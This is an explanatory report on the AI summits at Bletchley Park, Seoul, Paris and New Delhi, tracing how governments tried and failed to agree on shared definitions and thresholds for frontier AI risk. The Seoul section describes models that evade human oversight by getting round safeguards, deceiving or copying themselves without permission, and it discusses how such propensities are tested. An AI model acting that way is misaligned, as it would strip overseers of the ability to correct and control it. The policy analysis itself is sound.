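# International AI summits and the search for shared definitions of risk

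## What a summit declaration is, and what a shared definition of risk must contain

Governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Leaders and ministers attend, along with company executives, researchers and civil society groups. The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. One government offers to host, chooses the theme and tries to close the meeting with a text the others will endorse. The next summit is due in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

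The summit series began with concern about frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. A model at the frontier this year may be well behind it next year. A summit declaration is a joint political statement that governments endorse at a summit. Unlike a treaty, it is not legally binding. Its ability to change what governments do about a dangerous model depends a good deal on definitions, because two governments will struggle to act together against a risk if they disagree about whether a given model poses it.

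| Summit | Date | Host | Main text | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
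| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries in one count; 64 signatories, organisations included, in another |
| New Delhi | February 2026 (declaration dated 18–19 February) | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 88 countries and organisations on 21 February; 91 by 24 February |

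The number of signatories can depend on the text, the source and the date. The Bletchley Park figure comes from the host's list, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Seoul produced one text for leaders, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces, and another for a larger group of ministers, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). For Paris, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 countries, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, including bodies such as the African Union Commission. The New Delhi total rose when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, as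 IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported.

### From draft to endorsement

The host leads the drafting, and preparation can start long before the meeting. For Paris, a working group on AI governance met for seven months beforehand and included 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups, according to its Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

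Governments settle the declaration itself faster and mostly out of public view. The European Union is a partial exception, because its procedures leave a public record. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that the European Commission took drafts of the Paris statement to member states on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, collected written comments and submitted a final version on 4 February. A day later, the Council's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave member states until noon the next day to answer YES or NO on whether the Commission could endorse the text for the Union. The Council's secretariat extended the deadline twice, and by the evening of 6 February every member state had voted in favour. Italy added a statement, reproduced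 in the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025), that it lacked detail about a public-interest AI platform named in the text and so would decide later whether to join. That reservation went into the Council's minutes. If the Union's experience is typical, an endorsing government gets a few weeks to comment and then must accept or reject the whole text.

New Delhi followed much the same course. The draft that reached EU member states on 10 February 2026, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), still listed its endorsers as "A, B, C". Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration was widely expected on the Friday of the summit but came out late on Saturday, with both the United States and China among the endorsers. The published declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) differs from the 10 February draft in little beyond spelling and punctuation. Any explanation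 for the delay would be a guess, but the list of endorsers is the only other visible change.

To endorse a summit declaration, an authorised official only has to agree, and the host adds a name to the list. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, did this for the European Union in New Delhi, according to the Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). No parliament has to ratify the declaration, and a country can join late, as New Zealand did almost a year after the Bletchley meeting. A host can also publish a chair's summary in its own name. Britain published both a declaration and a summary in 2023, but the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) commits nobody else to its account of the discussion.

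Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states governed by international law. Lawyers look for signs that the parties meant to create legal obligations, such as the word "shall", a clause on entry into force, or a way to settle disputes. In summit declarations, governments instead "affirm", "resolve" and "take note". EU institutions classify these declarations as non-binding instruments. The label appears in the Council of the European Union's papers on Paris and, for New Delhi, in the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The declarations also leave out military AI. A footnote in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the Paris statement to civil uses and describes this as the approach of earlier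 summits too.

Still, endorsing a declaration has some consequences for a government, or it would be odd that the United States and Britain both declined to endorse the Paris declaration.

### The five parts of a full definition

Governments can name a danger in a declaration without defining it. A working definition of a risk is one precise enough that two governments applying it to the same model would reach the same answer. A full definition, with a consequence attached, has five parts:

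- name: the danger itself
- description: the capability or behaviour that makes a model dangerous
- threshold: the level at which that capability counts
- test: the way to measure it
- duty: what someone must then do

This list is the report's own standard, and no summit has adopted it. It is demanding for political texts, and many of their drafters never set out to meet it.

In Seoul, ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, by which they meant risks from frontier AI that would be grave without appropriate safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* highlights help in building biological and chemical weapons. Suppose governments A and B want to classify the same model by whether it helps make a biological weapon.

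Even naming a category of risk requires agreement on what it covers. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, falls under both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a model gives useful help with ricin, one party may classify the risk as biological and another as chemical, even before anyone has run a test.

The description has to specify who receives the help and at what stage. Helping a beginner do work they could never have done alone is different from saving a trained virologist a week, and helping someone choose a pathogen is different from helping them grow or spread it. A and B also need a common baseline. A could compare the model with textbooks and a search engine, while B compares it with AI models already available. Under B's baseline, a long run of small improvements might never trigger a warning, because each new model adds only a little to the last.

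A shared definition of risk must include an agreed threshold, because without one, two governments can classify the same model in opposite ways from the same data. In a hypothetical study, researchers give 80 beginners a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Forty use only the internet, and 2 of them succeed. The other 40 use the internet and an AI model, and 5 succeed. Government A sets its threshold at a doubling of the success rate, so the model crosses it by raising the rate from 5% to 12.5%. Government B sets its threshold at success for half of all beginners, so the model falls well below it.

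Even if A and B had both chosen a doubling, they could still disagree about the test. If the model made no difference, chance alone would split seven successes at least this unevenly about 43% of the time, so a government that requires statistical confidence would say the trial had shown nothing. A written exam for the model costs far less than a laboratory trial and may give a more alarming result, since a model can know the answers and still fail to help a beginner complete the practical work. A and B therefore have to agree on the kind of test, the size of the sample, and whether to test the model with its refusals in place or with its safeguards removed.

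If A and B agreed on those four parts, they would classify the model alike but might still respond differently. A might forbid release while B asks only for a report, and the developer could then release the model from B's territory. The duty also affects bargaining over the other parts, because a government has a reason to argue for a higher threshold or an easier test if it knows that crossing the threshold will block a domestic company's product.

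### Two divisions the texts must bridge

For some governments, the urgent task is to keep the most capable models from causing severe harm, and they want agreement on that before the technology spreads much further. Others want above all to close the AI divide, the gap between countries in access to computing power, data, skills and models. A country shut out of the technology bears a loss now, whereas frontier risks can look like a forecast about other countries' companies. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026), an essay on the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, argues that much of the world sees economic exclusion as the immediate challenge, ahead of what it calls theoretical risks from frontier models. A government can want both safety tests and computing power, but the two aims compete, mainly for money and room on the agenda.

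The other division concerns how models are released. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces. ("Open source" strictly also requires open code and information about the training data.) Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. This difference affects the duty in a definition of risk, because a developer can restrict a closed model after a bad test result, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A country that relies on open-weight models for affordable access may see a strict threshold as a limit on its own supply. Whether open release adds to risk on balance is a separate dispute.

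These divisions don't match well with the split between North and South, or between democracies and autocracies. The Global South is a loose political label for developing and emerging states, which have very different interests in AI. India, Kenya, Nigeria and China all endorsed the safety language of Bletchley Park, and the United States and every EU member state endorsed the access-centred text of New Delhi. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China have all released open-weight models. Endorsement is weak evidence of priorities, since a government can accept a text whose emphasis it dislikes, but governments' statements at the UN dialogue were mixed too. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), human rights were absent from the statements of the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries), Türkiye and Japan, which is a rich democracy,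 but present in those of the EU, Australia and Uruguay, which belongs to the Group of 77.

### Two expectations about vague wording

Negotiators who face such divisions often resort to constructive ambiguity, deliberately vague wording that lets parties who disagree endorse the same text. Scholars disagree about what happens after the parties endorse it.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Two people can support the same law protecting an endangered species, one for the species' own sake and the other for the medicines it might yield. Similarly, a government that fears terrorists and one that fears a loss of human control over AI might both want the same test before a model's release.

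The fit with summits is imperfect, though. In Sunstein's central cases, people agree on a particular decision without stating the principle behind it. He also described the reverse, in which people accept a general principle but leave whoever applies it to decide what it covers. Much summit language looks more like this second kind of agreement. Governments accept that catastrophic misuse would be bad but have yet to agree on which models would count as dangerous.

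*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, explains why states might deliberately choose a looser text. It judges agreements by obligation, precision and delegation (whether a third party may interpret and apply the rules). Soft law is weak on at least one of these. It is easier to negotiate, takes less sovereignty from states, and suits uncertain subjects because states can learn before they commit themselves. A summit declaration is weak on all three, but by Abbott and Snidal's reasoning it could be a sensible first step for a technology that nobody understands well.

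The pessimistic view is that vague wording postpones a dispute to a worse time. Itay Fischhendler's *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution* (2008) examines the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, whose ambiguous terms on water made the deal easier to defend at home. But the negotiators had left out a clear rule for sharing water in a shortage, and the disagreement returned with the drought of 1999. Komaitis likewise expects the disagreements over AI that international institutions avoid to "migrate elsewhere", to national capitals, company boardrooms and negotiations among a few states.

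These accounts lead to different predictions. If vague wording helps, later texts should fill in more of the five parts than earlier ones, and governments should start doing things that need a common answer, such as running the same test on the same model or publishing a shared threshold, even if their reasons differ. If vague wording hides an unresolved disagreement, work should stall at the threshold, where negotiators have to replace an adjective with a number, and some governments should drop out as the drafts become specific. When a dangerous model appears or an accident happens, governments that endorsed the same sentence should then classify it differently.

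Neither pattern would be conclusive on its own, because governments may cooperate for reasons unrelated to a declaration, and an election or commercial rivalry can stall work that the wording would have allowed. Promises to deliver a named product by a set date are the best evidence, because anyone can check on that date whether the governments delivered it.

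## Bletchley Park, November 2023: the first common description of frontier risk

The first AI summit brought about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park, Britain's Second World War codebreaking centre outside London. Britain announced the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand, and discussions at the summit could affect only later texts.

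### Defining the frontier by comparison

In the declaration, governments describe frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The phrase comes from a discussion paper published a week earlier by the UK government, which remarked there that AI is hard to define because it changes so quickly. The declaration also covers "relevant" narrow AI, meaning specialised systems, if they could cause harm, but it gives no way to tell which systems are relevant.

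The word "today's" in the definition is ambiguous. If it means 1 November 2023, every later model as good as the best of that day counts, and the category grows to include cheap, ordinary products. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the category stays small but its members keep changing. Britain evidently intended the second meaning. Its chair's summary describes the frontier as constantly moving, and the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, an annex to the discussion paper, dates its account of what the term covers to October 2023.

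There is a decent case for defining the frontier by comparison, since any fixed figure that governments had chosen in November 2023 might have looked dated by the next summit and needed renegotiation. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, reported that the computing power used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million in ten years, which works out at a doubling about every five months. Cuéllar, who took part in the summit as president of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, expected that models trained with perhaps ten times the computing power of OpenAI's GPT-4 could arrive within a year.

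Defining frontier models by comparison with their rivals does not establish what they can do. Suppose a frontier model gives a beginner real help with a dangerous pathogen. When developers release stronger models a few months later, the first model no longer counts as frontier, even though it can still give the same help. Two governments could also disagree about which models count at any given time, since one might compare them across a wide range of tasks and the other on biology alone.

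### The dangers the governments named

The declaration describes two routes to harm, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", in which a system pursues something its makers did not want and people struggle to correct it. Governments wrote that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that amplify disinformation. They also agreed that the most significant capabilities of these models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a line that the UK government, as host, quoted in its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

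The declaration describes these risks cautiously. It says they "may" arise, and the governments admit that nobody fully understands the capabilities in question. A government could endorse every sentence while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. Before the summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) reported sceptics' complaint that people who warned of such dangers had not explained how these would arise in practice. The declaration doesn't answer that complaint, because it doesn't explain how, for example, a capability in biology would lead to an attack.

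### The clauses that made agreement possible

Governments with very different laws could accept this language because other clauses left them free to act on it as they chose. The Bletchley Declaration lets countries classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and later uses almost the same words to allow for differences in policy. On frontier risks, the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The condition applies only to acting, and each government judges for itself when action is appropriate. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in the short text.

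According to the UK government's summary, participants at the summit set out their own domestic frameworks, including the EU's AI Act (then still under negotiation), President Biden's new executive order on AI, and China's governance framework. A common classification of risk would probably have forced at least one of these governments to change its rules. The declaration instead promises "respective" risk-based policies, so each country writes its own. It also directs cooperation towards existing international bodies and further summits, which let governments avoid an argument about a new institution.

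The Bletchley Declaration covers everyday harms in a separate paragraph before it discusses frontier risk. That paragraph lists bias, privacy, fairness, transparency and human rights, and the governments call all of these issues "critically important". A minister concerned mainly with biased software in hiring or welfare could therefore endorse the declaration without ranking that problem below catastrophic risks.

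In the declaration, governments "welcome" policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and address the development gap, but this wording does not commit them to any spending. Alongside the declaration, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa.

### How rivals came to endorse one text

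The motives of individual governments are largely a matter of inference from what their ministers said.

On the first day, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, shared a stage with Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology. Two weeks earlier, her department had tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China (Henshall and Gordon, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). China's attendance was also controversial in Britain. The former prime minister Liz Truss criticised the invitation, and her successor, Rishi Sunak, replied that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, welcomed China's presence but thought it might be inappropriate for China to join certain sessions among "like-minded countries" (Fortune, 2023).

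Wu asked for much that the declaration lacks. Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that he said all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that he called for AI technologies to be public "on open source terms". RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) adds that he wanted AI to always remain under human control and proposed a testing system based on risk levels. The declaration he endorsed has no agreed risk levels or common tests. His delegation also promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks before. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* lists the initiative's main requests as more say for developing countries and equal weight for development and security.

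It was unclear whether China's endorsement reflected concern about the risks. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, told Henshall and Gordon that Beijing might simply be buying time for its own AI development. He also took Wu's line about equal rights as an allusion to the chip restrictions. Robert Trager of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms. Some Chinese scientists did seem worried. A week before the summit, some of them, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, had co-written a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that concern about catastrophic risk had grown in China's AI community and that the country's leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley. The praise was easy to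 give and could have been mere diplomacy, but the growth in expert concern is harder to explain that way.

ANI's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) quotes India's minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, as saying that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation for 10 to 15 years, and that this had led to toxicity, misinformation and weaponisation on social media. He wanted platforms to be accountable for harm to their users and a coalition of nations to set the rules, rather than "one country or two countries". In this speech, "safety" is largely about fixing existing problems on the internet. Sunak could use the same word to mean avoiding loss of control over a future model, and the declaration allows both meanings.

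Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia had less at stake in the text because none of them was home to a frontier developer. The "particularly strong responsibility" that the declaration places on such developers therefore fell on companies elsewhere. In return for their endorsement, the four countries got a place at the first meeting and the declaration's language on development. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'* noted that the three countries in its title were the only African endorsers. Britain gained too, since a list of endorsers that included the United States, China and Kenya made its summit look global. Its press release named Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia near the top.

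### Openness, left out of the text

The declaration does not mention open-weight release, although participants argued about it at the summit. According to Cuéllar, most of the AI safety community saw serious risks in completely open models, while a few "puritans" defended openness without exception. He thought accessible models raise the chance of misuse but could also keep economic power from concentrating in a few companies. The official summary describes a similar debate about the particular risks open models might pose and the innovation and transparency they might promote, including in safety techniques.

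Saying nothing about open release suited several governments. China's minister had just asked for it, while officials in other countries were starting to have doubts about it. Meta and Mistral AI, which had their own open-weight models, were also at the summit.

The comparative definition of frontier AI also let governments discuss frontier risk without deciding anything about the models that people can download. British officials expected open models to keep improving but stay behind the frontier. If they were right, an open model would usually fall outside the category, even when it could do everything that had worried governments about the leading closed model of a year or two earlier.

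### The objection to the agenda

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including human rights groups and trade unions, called it "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) sets out their complaint that the event was closed and marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. The signatories also objected to the summit's subject. In the passage that UNI Global Union quotes, they called the "existential risks" of frontier AI remote and speculative, and said that the corporations building these systems were the ones trying to shape the rules.

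Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had said that the small venue allowed only 100 attendees, Verdict reported. That limit does not explain who was invited. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, credited Britain with inviting governments from the Global South but called the region's non-governmental representation "middling at best". European and American research institutions, often with funding from large technology companies, took many of the places. Non-governmental guests were invited a month or less in advance, while a British visa took three weeks on average.

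Hall and Ray also suggested that governments may find it easier to agree on vague, long-term risks than on copyright or election disinformation, where each government already has interests to defend. If so, the Bletchley consensus was broad partly because it required little of the governments that joined it.

The host replied in its summary, which records participants as noting that work on frontier risks is "not mutually exclusive" with work on existing harms, and that present harms deserve the same energy. Writing from Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) similarly welcomed the agreement on catastrophic risk in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, but warned that it must not detract from work on concrete harms to vulnerable communities. The host's reply is logically sound, and the declaration covers both kinds of harm, but the reply doesn't address who chose the emphasis. Britain set the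 summit's five objectives, and the first four concerned frontier AI.

The charge that companies invented the danger to suit themselves is weaker. The declaration puts particular responsibility on those companies. Scientists in China and the West with no stake in the companies had also asked for stricter measures than the summit produced.

### What remained undefined

Measured against the five parts of a full definition, the declaration gets about as far as the second.

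| Part | What the Bletchley Declaration contains |
|---|---|
| Name | Misuse and loss of control, with special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation |
| Description | Broad: deliberate harm, or a system that departs from human intent |
| Threshold | None; "catastrophic" describes the harm, with no level of capability attached |
| Test | None in common; a general aim to develop evaluation metrics and testing tools |
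| Duty | None that a test result would trigger; governments "encourage" developers to be open about their plans |

Even the descriptions are thin, with nothing on whom a model would help, at which stage of the work, or compared with what.

Participants knew that thresholds were missing. Some suggested treating a model as dangerous, perhaps only once it reached certain capabilities, until its developer had shown it to be safe. It would then have to pass through "gates" before release. Others proposed standards for how often a system may fail or surprise its users. The summary lists both proposals among the more ambitious policies for later meetings. According to Cuéllar, the question of what capabilities or degree of complexity would make a model dangerous came up again in the closing session with Sunak and the US vice-president, Kamala Harris.

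On the second day, a much smaller group of governments made a more specific promise. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries and the EU, together with ten companies and company divisions, agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The governments planned to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute as its contribution. China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia are not on the list. Cuéllar wrote that China, Brazil and India had joined, but the official statement contradicts him, and he may have been thinking of the declaration.

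The absent governments may never have had the chance to join, so the shorter list is ambiguous evidence that agreement shrinks once a text becomes specific. Dowden had already spoken of sessions without China, and the statement refers to cooperation among governments with "aligned interests". But Hall and Ray report that Wu attended closed meetings of government leaders that day, which Britain did not acknowledge at the time. A lack of frontier companies cannot explain the absences, since Australia and Singapore took part without any.

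All the countries represented welcomed a scientific report on frontier AI, to be chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report was meant to give later negotiators a common body of evidence. South Korea agreed to co-host the next meeting within six months. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped governments would use that meeting to settle which safety standards had to be international and which each country could set for itself.

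## Seoul, May 2024: governments promise common thresholds for severe risk

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the eve of the meeting, a senior official in the Korean president's office predicted "noticeable progress" since Bletchley in defining the risks of AI and how to assess them (Nam, 2024, *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*). *The AI Seoul Summit*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the event as a "mini summit" with lower attendance and less press coverage than the first. Still, the ministers there described dangerous capabilities more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had, and they set themselves a deadline.

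### Two texts, and China in neither

Leaders met online on the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, and the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The declaration calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals" and notes the safety commitments that 16 companies made the same day. It also supports the new AI safety institutes and includes an annex on scientific cooperation between them. It does not define any risk or use the words "severe" or "threshold".

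The promises are in the Ministerial Statement, which ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a day later. The countries included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, so the larger and more varied group endorsed the more specific text. This is some evidence that governments don't drop out as drafts become more specific, though this draft committed them only to further work.

China endorsed neither text. Nam reported that the hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session, which explains its absence from the leaders' declaration. Its absence from the ministers' statement is harder to explain, because China sent officials to Seoul for that session and the UK government later reported that China had "engaged in" the discussions on safety. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications,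 Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists 19 governments as main participants, and China is the only one missing from the list of adopters. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also reported that day that China attended but did not join the agreements.

None of these accounts gives a reason, and neither Beijing nor the hosts seem to have offered one in public. The leaders' text mentions protecting "democratic values", but China was not invited to the session that adopted it, and the phrase does not occur in the ministers' statement. Brazil and Ireland also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the ministers' list (though Ireland has the EU's endorsement), so an absence can have an ordinary explanation. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* claims that Chinese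 representatives signed a ministerial statement, but the official lists contradict this.

### The dangers that ministers described

In paragraph 1.2 of the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement, governments recognise a role in setting frameworks for frontier models that are "commercially or publicly available" in their countries, and a growing role in promoting outside evaluations of models developed there. They also acknowledge that they share a role with companies, academics and civil society in identifying the thresholds at which risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations".

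To apply that phrase, a tester has to determine what the model could do with no safeguards or poor ones, and whether the developer's actual safeguards are good enough to prevent it. The paragraph's criteria for assessing risk don't separate these questions. Governments "may" consider a model's capabilities, limitations and propensities (what it tends to do), its safeguards and how well they resist attack, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the setting in which people use it, its reach, and "other relevant risk factors". Each item is sensible, but the items have no weights, and the last could include anything. Two governments could apply these criteria to the same model and reach different conclusions. One could call the risk severe because the model is dangerous without safeguards, while the other could call it acceptable because the model refuses dangerous requests and few people use it.

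Paragraph 1.3 is the most exact passage. Ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model's capability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. This wording avoids some disputes. Governments don't have to decide whether ricin is a chemical or a biological weapon, because the passage covers both. It also specifies who receives the help and includes help at any stage. The wording resembles that of UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the ministers cite. Since 2004, the resolution has required every state to deny such weapons to non-state actors. It also covers nuclear weapons, which the ministers left out. Agreement was presumably easier because governments had already accepted the underlying obligation.

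The threshold, though, depends on the word "meaningfully", and the ministers did not say which non-state actors the help must be meaningful to, or what baseline to compare it with. A non-state actor could be a teenager with a search engine or an organisation like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose trained chemists made the sarin that killed commuters on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

Paragraph 1.4 covers models that escape human control. It describes the danger as a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and its examples are getting round safeguards, manipulation and deception, and a model copying or adapting itself without a person's explicit permission. With weapons, a person supplies the bad intention, so it is enough to know what the model can do. But a model may evade oversight without anyone asking it to, so governments also need to know its propensity, or how often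 it does this. Testers measure capability by pushing a model as hard as they can to succeed, and propensity by giving it ordinary work and watching. A model might manage every escape that a tester sets it but never attempt one in normal use. Ministers admitted in the same paragraph that they needed more empirical data about highly agentic models, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

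Neither paragraph mentions cybersecurity, which governments had singled out at Bletchley along with biotechnology. The only severe risks the Seoul wording describes are chemical and biological weapons and evasion of oversight, though it does not rule out others.

### A promise with a deadline

The promise comes near the end of the statement, in paragraph W3. Ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which risk would be severe and to define the model capabilities that could pose such risks. They have "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. This deadline was an advance on Bletchley, where the smaller group that agreed to test models together had promised shared standards only "in due course".

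Still, the governments promised only proposals for thresholds. They did not name a body to write the proposals or commit to adopting them. The hosts described a firmer commitment. The UK government said countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds", and its technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced that "we will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The word "shared" does not appear in W3. The press release could reasonably have led readers to expect a common standard by early 2025, an expectation the statement did not support. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* repeats the hosts' version in its headline but later says the statement "lacked specificity".

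### What governments and experts did before Paris

Most of the visible work went through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In July 2024 it opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, citing the Seoul promise as its first example of the growing interest in thresholds. It asked how governments could identify specific thresholds and what requirements should apply to a system that exceeds one. Forty-five people or organisations replied.

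A survey of experts followed that autumn. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 experts invited took part, rating up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About two-thirds of those who gave a location were in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so the results are poor evidence of what experts in Kenya or Indonesia would accept. The questionnaire distinguished four kinds of threshold, illustrated below with invented examples.

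| Kind | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful biological attack |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, with the safeguards that would then be adequate | If beginners can complete a key laboratory step with the model's help, the developer must screen its users |
| Red line | A capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | The model can copy itself to outside computers without permission |
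| Training compute threshold | The amount of calculation used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations |

In W3, ministers promised work on both the level of risk and capabilities. Connecting the two is difficult, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, each must complete four separate steps, and a group without AI has a 5% chance at each step. The chance that any of them succeeds in a given year is about 10 × 0.05⁴, or 1 in 16,000. Suppose also that, in a laboratory trial, a model raises the success rate at one step to 12.5%. If the model helps only with that step, the yearly chance rises to about 1 in 6,400. If it helps equally with all four, the chance is about 1 in 410. A government with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would have to allow the model in the first case and restrict it in the second, based on the same trial. It would also have to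 guess the number of groups.

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, more mildly, letting governments do so (−0.42). Almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative, even as a range. They disagreed most about whether to base any threshold on training compute. Private-sector respondents tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while other respondents tended to support them (0.52). Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made support for thresholds look stronger than it is.

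Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported after its first year that it was working with industry, academics and international partners to "flesh out specific thresholds". In November 2024 it co-organised an invitation-only conference near San Francisco. The conference was billed as a "Road to France" event, but its subject was the safety policies that companies had promised to write for themselves, according to the institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*.

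On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the Institute and the OECD held a two-hour session on thresholds at a university outside the city. Ministers had hoped to have proposals to consider by then, but the programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, leaves open whether thresholds "could be a useful way" to put a shared understanding of risk into practice. The speakers came from AI companies, research groups, the EU's AI Office, the British institute, and the nuclear and aviation fields.

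OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises the participants' discussion. In aviation, the US regulator limits the probability of failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants thought a similar figure would be hard to set for frontier AI, because the systems are new, keep changing, and have few past incidents and no single purpose. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a fair objection, but it shows only that a new industry can start the discussion. Participants left open which evaluation methods to use and what anyone should do when a model crosses a threshold, among other questions.

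These efforts produced many opinions about thresholds but no published draft threshold for ministers to accept or reject. The Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds, and the New Delhi declaration a year later doesn't use the word "risk". The Seoul signatories don't appear to have adopted a common threshold elsewhere by October 2026, although an informal understanding between their testing bodies would be hard for outsiders to detect. Companies and individual lawmakers wrote their own thresholds.

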